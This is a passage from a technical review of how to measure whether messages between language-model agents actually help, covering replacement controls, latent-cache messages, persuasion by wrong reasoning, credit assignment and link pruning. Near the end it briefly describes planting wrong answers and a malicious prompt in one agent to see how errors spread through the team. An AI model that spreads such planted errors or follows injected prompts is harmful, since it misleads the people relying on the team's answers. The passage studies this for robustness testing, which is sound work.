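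The content-attributable gain can be divided in turn:

content-attributable gain = self-generated contrast + self-substitution gap

The self-generated contrast is accuracy with a self-written message minus accuracy with an other-example message, or 71 − 64 = +7. The self-substitution gap is accuracy with the real message minus accuracy with a self-written one, or 69 − 71 = −2. Together they add up to the difference between the real message and the other-example message, 69 − 64 = +5. Content about the question helps, but this receiver does better with its own message than with the other agent's. On these figures, the developer should let the receiver make its own notes and drop the sender.

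Both identities are arithmetic and hold for any four numbers. They don't require separate mechanisms to add up inside the model, as Cheng and colleagues point out about a similar division. The meaning of each term depends on how well the researcher chose the control. If the other-example messages were more misleading and accuracy with them fell to 50%, the content-attributable gain would rise from 5 to 19 points, even though the real message would be no more useful.

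Combining the two identities removes this dependence:

overall effect = (self-written − none) + self-substitution gap

In the example, the receiver gains 1 point by writing its own notes and loses 2 when the sender's message replaces them, for a net change of 1 − 2 = −1. This version doesn't use the other-example message, so it is the safer guide for deciding whether to keep a second agent. The content-attributable gain is still needed to find out whether the receiver uses a message's content.

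Zhang and Emu measure positive signaling separately, by testing whether a statistical model can predict from the message whether the sender's own answer was right. They compare the result with the result for shuffled labels. As in the matrix games, a positive result would show only that the message contains this information.

### Counting answers that any disturbance would change

An irrelevant change to the input will repair some wrong answers, so repaired answers alone don't show that a message supplied missing knowledge. The potential gain from always picking the better of two answers, which was 12 points in the earlier example with many changes, may also arise partly without relevant content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, tested how much of such a gain requires relevant content.

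The receiver was tested with a message for another question and, separately, with the answer options in a different order. Neither change gave any information about the right answer. The results were then resampled so that these changes altered as many answers as the real messages did. A perfect chooser between the original and new answers would have gained a median of 76% as much from the irrelevant changes as from the real messages. A count of repaired answers therefore needs a control that alters a similar number of answers, though this result doesn't show that 76% of the messages' effect was random.

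### Checking the experiment

Running the same condition twice shows how far apart predictions can be when the message hasn't changed. Distances between predictions can't be negative, so random variation always pushes them above zero. Zhang and Emu therefore compare positive listening and CIC with the distances they measure between identical runs. Since their receivers choose words partly at random, they also repeat some experiments with different random seeds.

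CIC and the content-attributable gain should both be zero when a researcher uses the replacement procedure to insert the original message. Any other result means that the procedure itself affects the receiver. Zhang and Emu also check that blocking the message removes every difference between the effects of real messages and messages from other examples. If a difference remains, information is reaching the receiver by another route.

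**Unreadable answers should stay in the results.** A strange message may cause the receiver to return no usable answer. Zhang and Emu count these cases as wrong. Leaving them out would make a harmful control look better than it was.

**Comparing results question by question can make the estimate more precise.** Suppose a receiver answers 1,000 questions and gets 69% right with the real message and 64% with a message from another example. If it gets 100 questions right only with the real message and 50 only with the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2.6 to 7.4 points. Treating the two conditions as unrelated samples would give about 0.9 to 9.1 points. The question-by-question interval is narrower because the 850 questions with the same result in both conditions add no uncertainty about the difference. When each question has several other-example messages, Zhang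 and Emu average their results first, so that four messages don't count as four separate questions.

To support a claim that messages have no meaningful effect, a researcher sets an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The researcher then tests whether the effect lies within that margin, usually by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval does.

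Zhang and Emu chose a margin of 1 point in either direction, and none of the intervals they plotted for the content-attributable gain and the self-substitution gap fell inside it. They used 40 to 100 questions for each combination of model and benchmark. If 15% of answers changed between conditions, as in the example above, meeting that margin would take about 4,000 questions, even if the observed difference were zero.

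Before seeing the results, Cheng and colleagues chose a margin of 2.8 points, the average gain claimed for the system they were testing. On the medical questions, the difference between real and mismatched messages was 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to 2.1, so they could conclude that any benefit from matching was smaller than the claimed gain. A different margin could have changed that conclusion, so it matters that they chose the margin first.

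### Limits of replacing one message

Most of these experiments replace one message for only one receiver. In the Mozart team, the answer writer gets both the fact finder's note and the reasoner's note that Vienna lies on the Danube. If a researcher replaces only the fact finder's note to the answer writer, the answer will probably stay the same. The fact finder may still have contributed, because the reasoner may have got Vienna from its note. To include this indirect effect, the researcher has to replace the fact finder's note for both receivers and run the reasoner again.

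Conversations over several rounds are harder to test this way. Changing a message in the first round can alter the reply, which alters the next message, until the changed conversation has little in common with the original. The difference in the final answers still shows the total effect of the first change, but not the effect of any particular later message. *Beyond Final Accuracy* avoids this problem by testing each revision from the stored first answers and never passing a revised answer on. Its results therefore describe single exchanges and may not predict what happens in a long debate.

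The number of runs also grows quickly. Zhang and Emu's design takes seven receiver runs per question for a single message: one with no message, one with the real message, one with a self-written message and four with other-example messages. Testing the ten messages of the earlier five-agent team with four replacements each would take 80 model calls per question, compared with 20 for removing each message once. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by testing a sample of questions or only the links that matter most to them.

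Finally, CIC requires the probabilities that the receiver assigns to its possible outputs. Jaques and colleagues could read these directly from their networks, and in a later experiment they trained each agent to predict the others' actions instead. Many commercial language models return only text, so a researcher would have to run the same prompt many times and count the answers to estimate the probabilities. The content-attributable gain and the self-substitution gap can be calculated from graded answers alone, so they are easier to use with such models, provided the researcher can control what the receiver reads.

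## What replacing messages has shown

Researchers have replaced messages in teams of models that exchange text and in teams that exchange latent messages, which are internal states that one model passes to another without converting them to text. Results for text may not hold for latent messages, or vice versa, because the receiver processes text as ordinary input, while a latent message enters its internal computation directly.

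### Latent messages on questions the receiver can answer alone

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS, a system in which an agent passes its key–value cache, the intermediate results a model stores as it reads and writes, to another agent. They ran the agents on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and used three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The table splits the overall effect of messages, in percentage points, into the effect of a message produced for a different question and the content-attributable gain.

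| Benchmark and model | Questions × runs | Overall effect | Other-example effect | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

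On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, messages seemed to change accuracy very little overall because two effects nearly cancelled out. Messages for other questions lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and content about the right question recovered about 5. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. With Qwen3-8B, the overall effect was again small, but messages for other questions raised accuracy and content about the right question lowered it.

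On MATH-500, messages about other problems produced more than half of the 4B receiver's gain and about four fifths of the 8B receiver's. The interval for the gain attributable to the messages' content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points for the 4B receiver and includes zero for the 8B. Irrelevant messages might raise accuracy by shortening the receiver's reasoning. Each response is limited to 2,048 tokens, and a model that reasons at length can run out before it answers, which counts as wrong. Counting the unfinished answers in each condition would test this explanation.

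The self-substitution gap compares the receiver's accuracy when given the sender's message with its accuracy when given a message it wrote itself. With Qwen3-4B, the gap was −2.00 points on GSM8K and +6.67 on MATH-500, and both intervals include zero. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it was +10.00, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Zhang and Emu conclude from the 8B result that a separate agent can add value even when the content-attributable gain is small. However, little of that value can have come from what the sender worked out about the problem. The figures imply that the sender's messages about other problems raised the receiver's accuracy by 8 points over no message, while the receiver's own messages left it unchanged.

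These samples are very small. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, 10 points is four of 40 questions in a single run, and the 1.88-point gain attributable to content is less than one question. No result established equivalence either.

Zhang and Emu also found that changes in a receiver's predictions were a poor guide to its accuracy. Some runs on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge had large shifts in the first predicted token without an overall gain in accuracy, while some on MATH-500 had small shifts and a clear gain.

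Cheng and colleagues tested the same system with 500 questions and five runs per condition. On GSM8K, real messages scored 1.52 points higher than mismatched ones with Qwen3-4B (90% interval 1.08 to 1.96), and the difference with Qwen3-8B was 0.00 points (−0.98 to 0.98). Both figures are closer to zero than the +5.17 and −2.29 in the smaller study, as one would expect if small samples had exaggerated the differences. In all seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark, they established that real and mismatched messages were equivalent within a margin of 2.8 points. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no benefit from matching but did not establish equivalence.

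Cheng and colleagues took the GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions from the benchmarks' training sets. A model that had memorized some of them would need the messages less, which would push the difference towards zero. However, replacing the states with random numbers of the same scale reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the receiver did need well-formed states, even though it mattered little which question they were about.

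### Latent messages with facts that only the sender has

Cheng and colleagues then ran the same replacement on a task that the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender read a list pairing four made-up names with four made-up code words. The receiver saw only a question asking which name went with a certain code word, and four answer options.

With the real message, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly over three runs. When the sender had read a list that couldn't answer the question, the receiver got 24% right, about the rate for guessing. With a message about another question's list, it got 11% right, because in about 64% of cases it chose the option that message indicated. The four other models also did better with real messages than with mismatched ones, by 61 to 91 percentage points.

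A message may not supply the information its receiver needs. Cheng and colleagues tested Cache-to-Cache (C2C), which uses a trained converter to pass one model's cache to a different model, on the same task. Its receiver got 23.0% right with real messages and 22.7% with mismatched ones. The receiver in KVComm, which passes on the cache from only some of a model's layers, got 31.6% right with real messages and 22.6% with mismatched ones. The same receiver scored at least 99.6% in both systems when the list was in its own prompt, so the task itself was easy.

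Gazzaev and colleagues found large effects of message content in diffusion language models, which start with a text of blanks and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. During these revisions, the agents sent each other messages made of four vectors of 128 numbers. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained a small adapter for each task to encode and decode the messages.

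They used three tasks. In the lookup task, the agents had to follow a chain of two to four facts divided between them. In the request task, one agent knew which of ten slots to look up and the other had the table of codes, so they had to exchange a request and a reply. In the science task, each agent had one of the two facts supporting the answer to a QASC benchmark question, mixed with four distracting facts. The lookup task used a small model called Tiny-A2D, and the other two used Dream-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

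| Task | Examples | No message | Real message | Message for another example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lookup | 2,000 | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 |
| Request | 1,024 | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Science | 1,000 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 |

The content effect, the difference between the last two columns, was 63.6 points on the lookup task (95% interval 61.5 to 65.8) and 34.0 on the science task (30.7 to 37.2). For messages of zeros, random numbers or the receiver's own states, Gazzaev and colleagues report only that accuracy on the lookup task stayed near chance. The receiver's own states could hardly have helped there, since the receiver lacked the other agent's facts.

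When the researchers changed one of the sender's facts in the lookup task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of examples and gave the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9%. This is good evidence that the message transmitted the fact. But they had trained the adapter partly on pairs of matching and mismatched messages so that messages would distinguish between facts. The results therefore show that agents can learn to use such a channel, but not that they would do so without training.

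Training may also explain why a wrong message on the science task was so much worse than no message. The researchers trained the encoder to preserve the answer label, so a message taken from a question with a different answer would point the receiver to a particular wrong option.

The timing of messages also mattered. On the science task, the agents did better with a single exchange just before the answer (87.8%) than with four rounds (80.8%). On the request task, they scored only 10.8% with a single late exchange, because the second agent got the request too late to look up the code. A message can therefore show little effect in a replacement test even if it would have helped at another time.

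### What a perfect chooser gains from any change

An oracle, the perfect chooser described earlier, gains from almost any change, so developers may be wrong to take its gain as a sign that messages contain useful content. Suppose a receiver gets 60 of 100 questions right. Reordering its answer options turns 10 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, so its accuracy falls to 56%. An oracle that can choose between the two sets of answers gets 66 right because it keeps the 6 corrected answers and avoids the 10 new errors, even though the new order contained no information about the questions. The more answers a change affects, the more the oracle tends to gain.

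In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li and colleagues compared real messages with irrelevant changes (a message for another question or rotated answer options) that altered as many answers. The real messages were either text, in which a helper agent wrote background knowledge without answering the question, or latent, using C2C.

As noted earlier, irrelevant changes reproduced a median of 76% of the oracle's gain across seven combinations of models and benchmarks (interval 68% to 89%). The median rose to 85% (73% to 94%) when the researchers matched the changes separately on the questions the receiver had answered correctly on its own and those it had answered incorrectly.

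The next table gives accuracy in percent in all but the last two columns. Those give the oracle's gain from irrelevant changes divided by its gain from each kind of real message, without the separate matching. A ratio of 1 means the oracle gained as much from irrelevant changes as from real messages. The receivers had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters in the small, medium and large pairs.

| Pair and benchmark | Alone | With text | With C2C | Ratio for text | Ratio for C2C |
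|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, OpenBookQA | 38.4 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Small, ARC-Challenge | 36.8 | 42.1 | 51.8 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Medium, OpenBookQA | 66.0 | 70.5 | 65.5 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Medium, ARC-Challenge | 72.6 | 73.9 | 67.6 | 0.74 | 1.71 |
| Large, OpenBookQA | 83.2 | 86.9 | 80.6 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| Large, ARC-Challenge | 89.6 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Large, MMLU-Pro | 48.5 | 49.9 | 46.7 | 0.86 | 1.25 |

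The ratio for text is below 1 in every row, significantly so in five, which suggests that text messages contributed some relevant content. The evidence is weaker with the separate matching, where only two of six ratios are significantly below 1. For C2C, only the small pair did better than irrelevant changes. The large pair's result is consistent with a quite different test of the same two models, in which Cheng and colleagues found no sign that C2C passed on the sender's facts.

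Text raised ordinary accuracy in all seven rows, and these ratios are no reason to doubt those gains. Unlike the oracle's gain, accuracy falls when a message turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Li and colleagues also varied the information given to the helper. On 744 held-out OpenBookQA questions, the large receiver scored 83.1% alone and 87.0% with the usual text message. When they also gave the helper the science fact behind each question, the receiver scored 91.1%. The gain over the receiver alone rose from 3.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.8) to 8.1 points (5.9 to 10.2).

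Messages helped mostly on questions where the receiver had low confidence in its own answer. In a test on 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions, a Llama-3.1-8B receiver skipped the message whenever its confidence was high enough, which happened on 794 questions (68%). Only 15 of those answers differed from the ones it gave with the message, and the team kept 3.24 of the 3.41 points it gained from always using messages.

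### Text that persuades whether or not it is right

The experiments so far compare messages about the right question with messages about a different one. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li and colleagues instead varied how much content the messages contained about the same question. They took cases where one Qwen3-4B agent was right and another was wrong, and let each in turn revise its answer after reading the other's message. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, provided 116 cases in each direction.

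| What the receiver read | Adopted the sender's right answer | Adopted the sender's wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the sender's answer | 45 (39%) | 23 (20%) |
| The sender's full reasoning | 93 (80%) | 67 (58%) |

The reasoning was nearly as persuasive when it led to a wrong answer, raising adoption by 41 points for right answers and 38 points for wrong ones. Without any message, the receiver corrected 7% of its wrong answers and kept 98% of its right ones.

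A different revision policy made the receiver more resistant to messages, so it kept more of its right answers but corrected fewer of its wrong ones. With full reasoning, the first rate rose from 42% to 67% and the second fell from 80% to 57%. The average of the two rates rose by only 0.86 points, with an interval from −5.17 to 6.90.

Gong and colleagues found the same vulnerability in five receivers on five benchmarks. Wrong messages changed up to 32% of the answers a receiver would otherwise have got right. Filtering out unreliable messages recovered part of the lost accuracy.

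### Replaying decisions in strategic games

Some tasks have no correct answer, so researchers measure a change in behaviour instead. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, with each agent choosing A or B in every round. In half the games, the agents could exchange a one-sentence message before each choice. The messages were cheap talk, meaning they did not directly affect the payoffs or bind the sender.

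The study covered 19,200 games with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, agents switched between A and B from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Average payoffs also rose with messages in all four types of game, which matters because switching less isn't necessarily better play.

To find out what in the messages had this effect, Lorè and colleagues went back to 38,400 decisions from games with messages. They left the record of earlier rounds unchanged, replaced the latest message and calculated how likely the agent now was to choose A. If that probability is *p* in one round and *p*′ in the next, the expected rate of switching is

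*p*(1 − *p*′) + (1 − *p*)*p*′ = (*p*′ − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) + *p*′(1 − *p*′)

The squared term measures how far the agent's preference moved from one round to the next, and the other two measure how undecided it was in each round. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.16, so the expected rate is 0.74.

The next table shows how many points each replacement reduced expected switching by, compared with no message. A negative number means more switching. The 95% intervals extend no more than about 1 point either way.

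| Text in place of the message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Partner's message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Partner's message, presented as the agent's own | 4.38 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Agent's own message | 4.73 | 1.59 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Unrelated text | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
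| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's message | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

For Qwen, the size of the content effect depends on the control. Switching was 13 points lower with the partner's message than with no message, about 6 points lower than with plain unrelated text, and 21 points lower than with unrelated text presented as the partner's message. Plain unrelated text reduced switching by 7.39 points compared with no message, 6.44 by making Qwen more decided and 0.95 by reducing movement between rounds. The partner's message had a slightly larger effect through decidedness (8.72 points) and a much larger one through movement between rounds (4.22 points).

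Qwen's own message worked as well as the partner's when the prompt presented it as the partner's. The content and apparent source both mattered, but the message didn't have to come from another agent, perhaps partly because both agents tended to write similar messages.

For Falcon, plain unrelated text did about as much as the real message. In games without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents switched in every round. Lorè and colleagues suggest that a tendency to avoid repeating the last output could produce this pattern, though they didn't test it. If so, text of any kind might interrupt that tendency, which could explain why the presence of some text matters.

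Messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points in the full games, but in the replays, replacing its partner's latest message with nothing made almost no difference. All the replayed decisions came from games in which the agents had already been exchanging messages. Earlier messages may therefore have already settled Granite's behaviour, an effect that a replay changing only the latest message can miss.

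Averages can also hide strong responses that run in opposite directions. In another replay, Lorè and colleagues gave agents a standard message that stressed either mutual benefit or the sender's own interest. The choice of message shifted Gemma's expected switching by 11.90 points in one direction if the partner had last chosen A, and by 24.32 points in the other if the partner had last chosen B.

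### Where content mattered and where presence was enough

The clearest comparison is between the two tasks that Cheng and colleagues gave to Qwen3-8B, because both used the same system and replacement method. Matching the message to the question added 89 points when only the sender had the facts, but made no measurable difference on GSM8K, where the receiver had the whole question. The science task falls between these extremes. The receiver lacked one of the two facts but could still answer 72.6% of the questions, and real messages added 8.2 points.

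The MedQA experiment shows that a message's content can also matter when the sender has no private facts. Both agents had read the same question, so the sender's reasoning could change the receiver's answer but couldn't give it new evidence. This may be why the reasoning made right answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones.

In several other cases, much of the effect comes from the presence of a message. These include MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, Falcon's games, and the medical questions on which Cheng and colleagues compared zeros with mismatched states.

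None of the text experiments reports accuracy for all four basic conditions: no message, the real message, a message for another question, and a message the receiver wrote itself. The best evidence on whether a second agent is necessary therefore comes from experiments with latent messages, which most deployed agent teams don't use.

Nearly all of these findings also rest on small open models. The latent experiments used models with at most about 14 billion parameters, and they need access to internal states that commercial services don't usually provide. The text experiments could run on commercial models, but they mostly used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Exceptions include GPT-4o-mini in the study by Gong and colleagues and a pair of 32-billion-parameter models in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*.

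Model size probably affects the results. On OpenBookQA, text messages added 8.2 points for the small pair, 4.4 for the medium pair and 3.8 for the large pair. They also changed far fewer of the large receiver's answers. Stronger models may gain even less from messages about questions they can already answer. The results with private facts are more likely to hold for stronger models, since they can't work out a random code word they have never seen either.

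## Removing agents and links, and dividing the credit

A developer can use ablations to decide which parts of a team to keep. The change in the result when one part is missing is that part's leave-one-out effect. For agent *i* in a team *N*, it is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

where *v* is the accuracy of the team in brackets. A positive effect means that the team does better with the agent. The same subtraction works for a link or a message.

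Removing an agent changes more than removing a link, because it takes that agent's messages away from every agent that received them. In a team that votes on its answer, removing an agent also removes its vote, so the result can change even if no other agent used its messages.

### Three agents with the same answer

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each send the correct answer to a writer that cannot work it out alone. If the developer removes only A, the writer still gets the answer from B and C. The same happens if the developer removes only B or only C, so each agent has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But if the developer concludes that all three are useless and removes them, the team loses the answer.

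Each zero is correct, because the team can do without any one agent while the other two remain. The mistake is adding the effects up, which can also give too much credit. If an answer requires two facts and two agents hold one each, removing either agent loses the answer. Each agent then has an effect of 1, for a total of 2, although the team gained only one right answer.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids both errors. Imagine that the agents join the writer one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in the result when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Three agents can join in six orders:

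| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For a team of *n* agents, the general formula is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* of agents other than *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in *S* join before *i*. For agent A, only the empty group adds to the sum, and its factor is 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3.

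Shapley values add up to the difference between the full team's result and the result the writer gets alone. If the writer can solve the question without help, no agent changes anything by joining, and all three values are zero. The Shapley value therefore distinguishes a team with spare copies of a necessary message from a team whose messages are unnecessary, whereas leave-one-out effects are zero in both cases.

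The same calculation works with accuracies. Suppose a writer gets 40% right alone, 70% with either of two helpers and 72% with both. Each helper has a leave-one-out effect of 2 points and a Shapley value of (30 + 2) / 2 = 16 points. The leave-one-out effect is the relevant measure for a developer who wants to delete one helper, because accuracy would fall by 2 points. The helpers' combined contribution is the sum of their Shapley values, 32 points.

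The disadvantage is the number of runs required. Each agent can be present or absent, so five agents form 2⁵ = 32 subsets. Five runs of each subset on 200 questions would take 32,000 team runs, compared with 6,000 for the full team and the five versions with one agent missing. The earlier five-agent team with ten links has 1,024 subsets of links. Sampling some of the orders at random reduces the number of runs but makes the estimates less precise.

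Both methods also assume that a partial team behaves normally. But a validator with nothing to validate may react to the missing input, as a receiver can react to an empty message. This problem is worse for the Shapley value, because many of the subsets it uses are far smaller than the team the developer designed.

Trainers can reward each agent by its leave-one-out effect, which is how much worse the team does without that agent's output. This would avoid reinforcing agents that did nothing useful, which happens when every agent gets the same reward for a right answer. But in the example with three copies of the answer, all three agents would get zero reward, so training would not reinforce sending the answer. Shapley values would give each agent a third of the reward, but computing them would require running eight versions of the team for every question.

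### Finding the links a team needs

AgentDropout removes links according to learned weights. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* instead presents E2-Explainer, a method based on the effects of removing one link at a time. For each link, the researchers run the full team five times on a question and the team without that link another five times. They then measure how much the average accuracy falls, and count any increase as zero.

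Since removing a link often leaves accuracy unchanged, they also measure how much more the final answers vary. They group answers with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of the five answers in each group. *H* is 0 when all five agree and ln 5, or 1.61, when all differ. The score of a link is

0.8 × (fall in accuracy) + 0.2 × (rise in entropy) / ln 5

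For example, suppose the full team answers correctly in all five runs. Without the link, it gives the right answer three times and the same wrong answer twice. Accuracy falls by 0.4 and entropy rises from 0 to 0.67, so the link scores 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40.

Five runs is a small sample, and because any increase in accuracy after removing a link counts as zero, chance can only raise the link's score. On a question that a team gets right half the time, a link with no effect would appear to improve accuracy in about 38% of comparisons. The rule also gives harmful links the same accuracy score as useless ones, although the harmful links are the ones a developer would most want to remove.

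Testing every link for every new question would take too much computation. The researchers therefore rank the links for 40 questions from each benchmark and train a small neural network to predict which links and agents to keep. Its inputs are the question, the agents' roles and the existing links. By default it removes 25% of the links and 20% of the agents.

They tested it on six benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, with Qwen3-8B as the agents and topologies from four design programs. Token use fell by 20.1% to 25.6%, depending on the program, and average accuracy rose by 0.44 to 1.09 points. Accuracy rose in 16 of the 24 combinations of program and benchmark, fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

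G-Designer, a program that designs a topology for each question, had the largest average gain. The researchers also pruned its topologies by other amounts.

| Links removed | Agents removed | Change in tokens | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0% | −1.7% | +0.42 |
| 50% | 0% | −2.2% | +0.15 |
| 75% | 0% | −5.3% | +0.51 |
| 25% | 20% | −25.1% | +1.09 |
| 50% | 20% | −23.3% | −0.62 |
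| 25% | 40% | −42.6% | −0.91 |

Removing three quarters of the links hardly changed average accuracy, which suggests that most messages between these agents were unnecessary. But in the traces the researchers publish, a final agent reads the output of every remaining agent, so these results mainly concern messages sent before that step. The choice of links also seems to matter, because accuracy on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and the coding benchmark HumanEval usually fell when the researchers removed links at random.

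Removing links saved few tokens because every agent still had to write its own answer. Most of the savings came from removing agents, but removing 40% of them lowered accuracy on HumanEval by 6.5 points.

The accuracy gains are less certain than the savings. The MMLU test has only 153 questions, so G-Designer's gain of 1.09 points is fewer than two questions per run. The researchers also chose the default from six settings by comparing them on G-Designer's topologies, which makes G-Designer's average gain look better than it would on new data. The other three programs provide a fairer test, and their average gains are 0.44 to 0.58 points.

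The savings exclude the tokens used to score the links. Scoring a team with six links would take 60 team runs per question, or 2,400 for 40 questions. If each later run used 25% fewer tokens, the team would have to answer about 9,600 questions to save as many tokens as the scoring used.

### When removing an agent changes the answer

The same paper gives an example in which the agents were asked which worker uses a "paddy wagon". In the full team, a "Knowledgeable Expert" sent two other agents a note linking the term to police officers, and the team answered correctly. The pruned team had no such expert, and a "Mathematician" agent now took the term literally, as a wagon for unmilled rice, and chose "rice farmer". The "Historian" read its message and agreed. Two other agents still chose "police officer", but the final agent returned "rice farmer".

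The missing note may have caused the error, since the Mathematician read the expert's note only in the full team. But the researchers caution that the two runs are independent samples, so the difference doesn't prove that removing the expert caused the mistake. Repeating both versions would show whether the Mathematician often makes this mistake without the note.

Another example shows why the caution is necessary. Dave has 59 files and 15 apps on his phone, deletes some of each, and has 30 files and 12 apps left. How many apps did he delete? The full team answered 47, because a "Mathematical Analyst" subtracted 12 from 59 and two later agents repeated the error. After the researchers removed one of the later agents, a "Programming Expert", the team correctly answered 3.

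However, the analyst had read only the question in both runs, so removing a later agent could not have corrected its calculation. The analyst happened to get the problem right the second time, and the final agent then received only correct answers.

### How errors and right answers spread

Researchers can also avoid the problem of partial teams by changing what an agent writes instead of removing the agent. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with six GPT-3.5 agents on 1,000 MMLU questions for each topology. They instructed one agent to give a wrong answer on the 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, and put the right answer in one agent's prompt for the 500 that it had answered incorrectly.

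Their measure for one agent, CAPE, is 1 if the change makes a right final answer wrong or a wrong one right, and 0 otherwise. They combine the agents' values into a score for the topology:

TCTE = (1/*N*) × Σ CAPEᵢ / √*d*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of agents and *d*ᵢ is the number of links agent *i* has. A high score is bad when the planted answer is wrong and good when it is right.

Shen and colleagues started with a fully connected team and removed links at random until only a chain remained. When they planted errors, the score was up to 19% lower in the chain. When they planted right answers, it was 10.5% higher in the fully connected team. The same links spread both correct answers and mistakes, and the team was most accurate with a moderate number of links.

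The score probably understates how much more often planted answers changed the result in the fully connected team than in the chain. In a fully connected team of six, each agent has five links, so the formula divides its CAPE by 2.24. In a chain, it divides by only 1.41 for the four middle agents and by 1 for the two at the ends. If planted answers changed the result equally often in both teams, the chain would score about 80% higher, but it scored lower.

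This experiment shows what the links can transmit. In normal use, no agent has the answer key in its prompt, so the result doesn't show how often agents correct one another through messages. Some answers would also change just from running the team again.

A later test in the same paper complicates the conclusion that sparse teams resist errors. When Shen and colleagues put a malicious prompt into one agent, chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their performance, while a topology designed with the paper's own method lost 1.24%. The original score averages over all agents, but the damage from one bad agent in a chain may depend heavily on its position. The later experiments also used a different model, GPT-4o.

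### When votes stop being independent

If messages spread errors, agreement between agents becomes weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time. When they all agree, they are right about 93% of the time (0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027)). If two of them always copy the third, every vote is unanimous but only 70% are right, and a unanimous vote looks the same as one from independent agents.

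*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* compares the share of agents' votes that went to the winning answer with the team's actual accuracy on five benchmarks. The agents either worked independently or exchanged messages in one of four patterns: a debate, a chain, a tree or a hub with spokes. For independent agents solving school arithmetic problems, the vote share was lower than the accuracy because wrong answers were scattered. For agents in a chain answering TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the vote share was higher than the accuracy because agents often converged on the same mistake. Across pairs of agents, communication structure predicted correlated success and failure better than the underlying model did.

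The CAGE-CAL method estimates how likely a team's answer is to be right. It matches each team run with a run in which the same agents answer without exchanging messages. It represents both runs as graphs of how the agents depend on one another, and a neural network converts the graphs into a probability.

CAGE-CAL reached an AUROC of 83.6%, compared with 72.8% for vote share alone. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Most of the improvement came from the graph of the actual team, since a version that used only that graph reached 81.3%. Adding the graph of agents working without communication raised this by 0.64 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Knowing how agents depend on one another helped, but the experiment gives little evidence that a developer needs a second run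 without messages to estimate confidence.

### Assigning blame for a failure

When a team fails, a developer may want to know which part caused the failure. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, asked the agents themselves. Each agent votes privately for the component or components it considers responsible, and the method adds up the votes. The researchers tested four versions, in which agents voted:

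- from the log of the session alone
- after writing an assessment of their own and others' behaviour
- after also reading everyone else's assessments
- after also questioning one another

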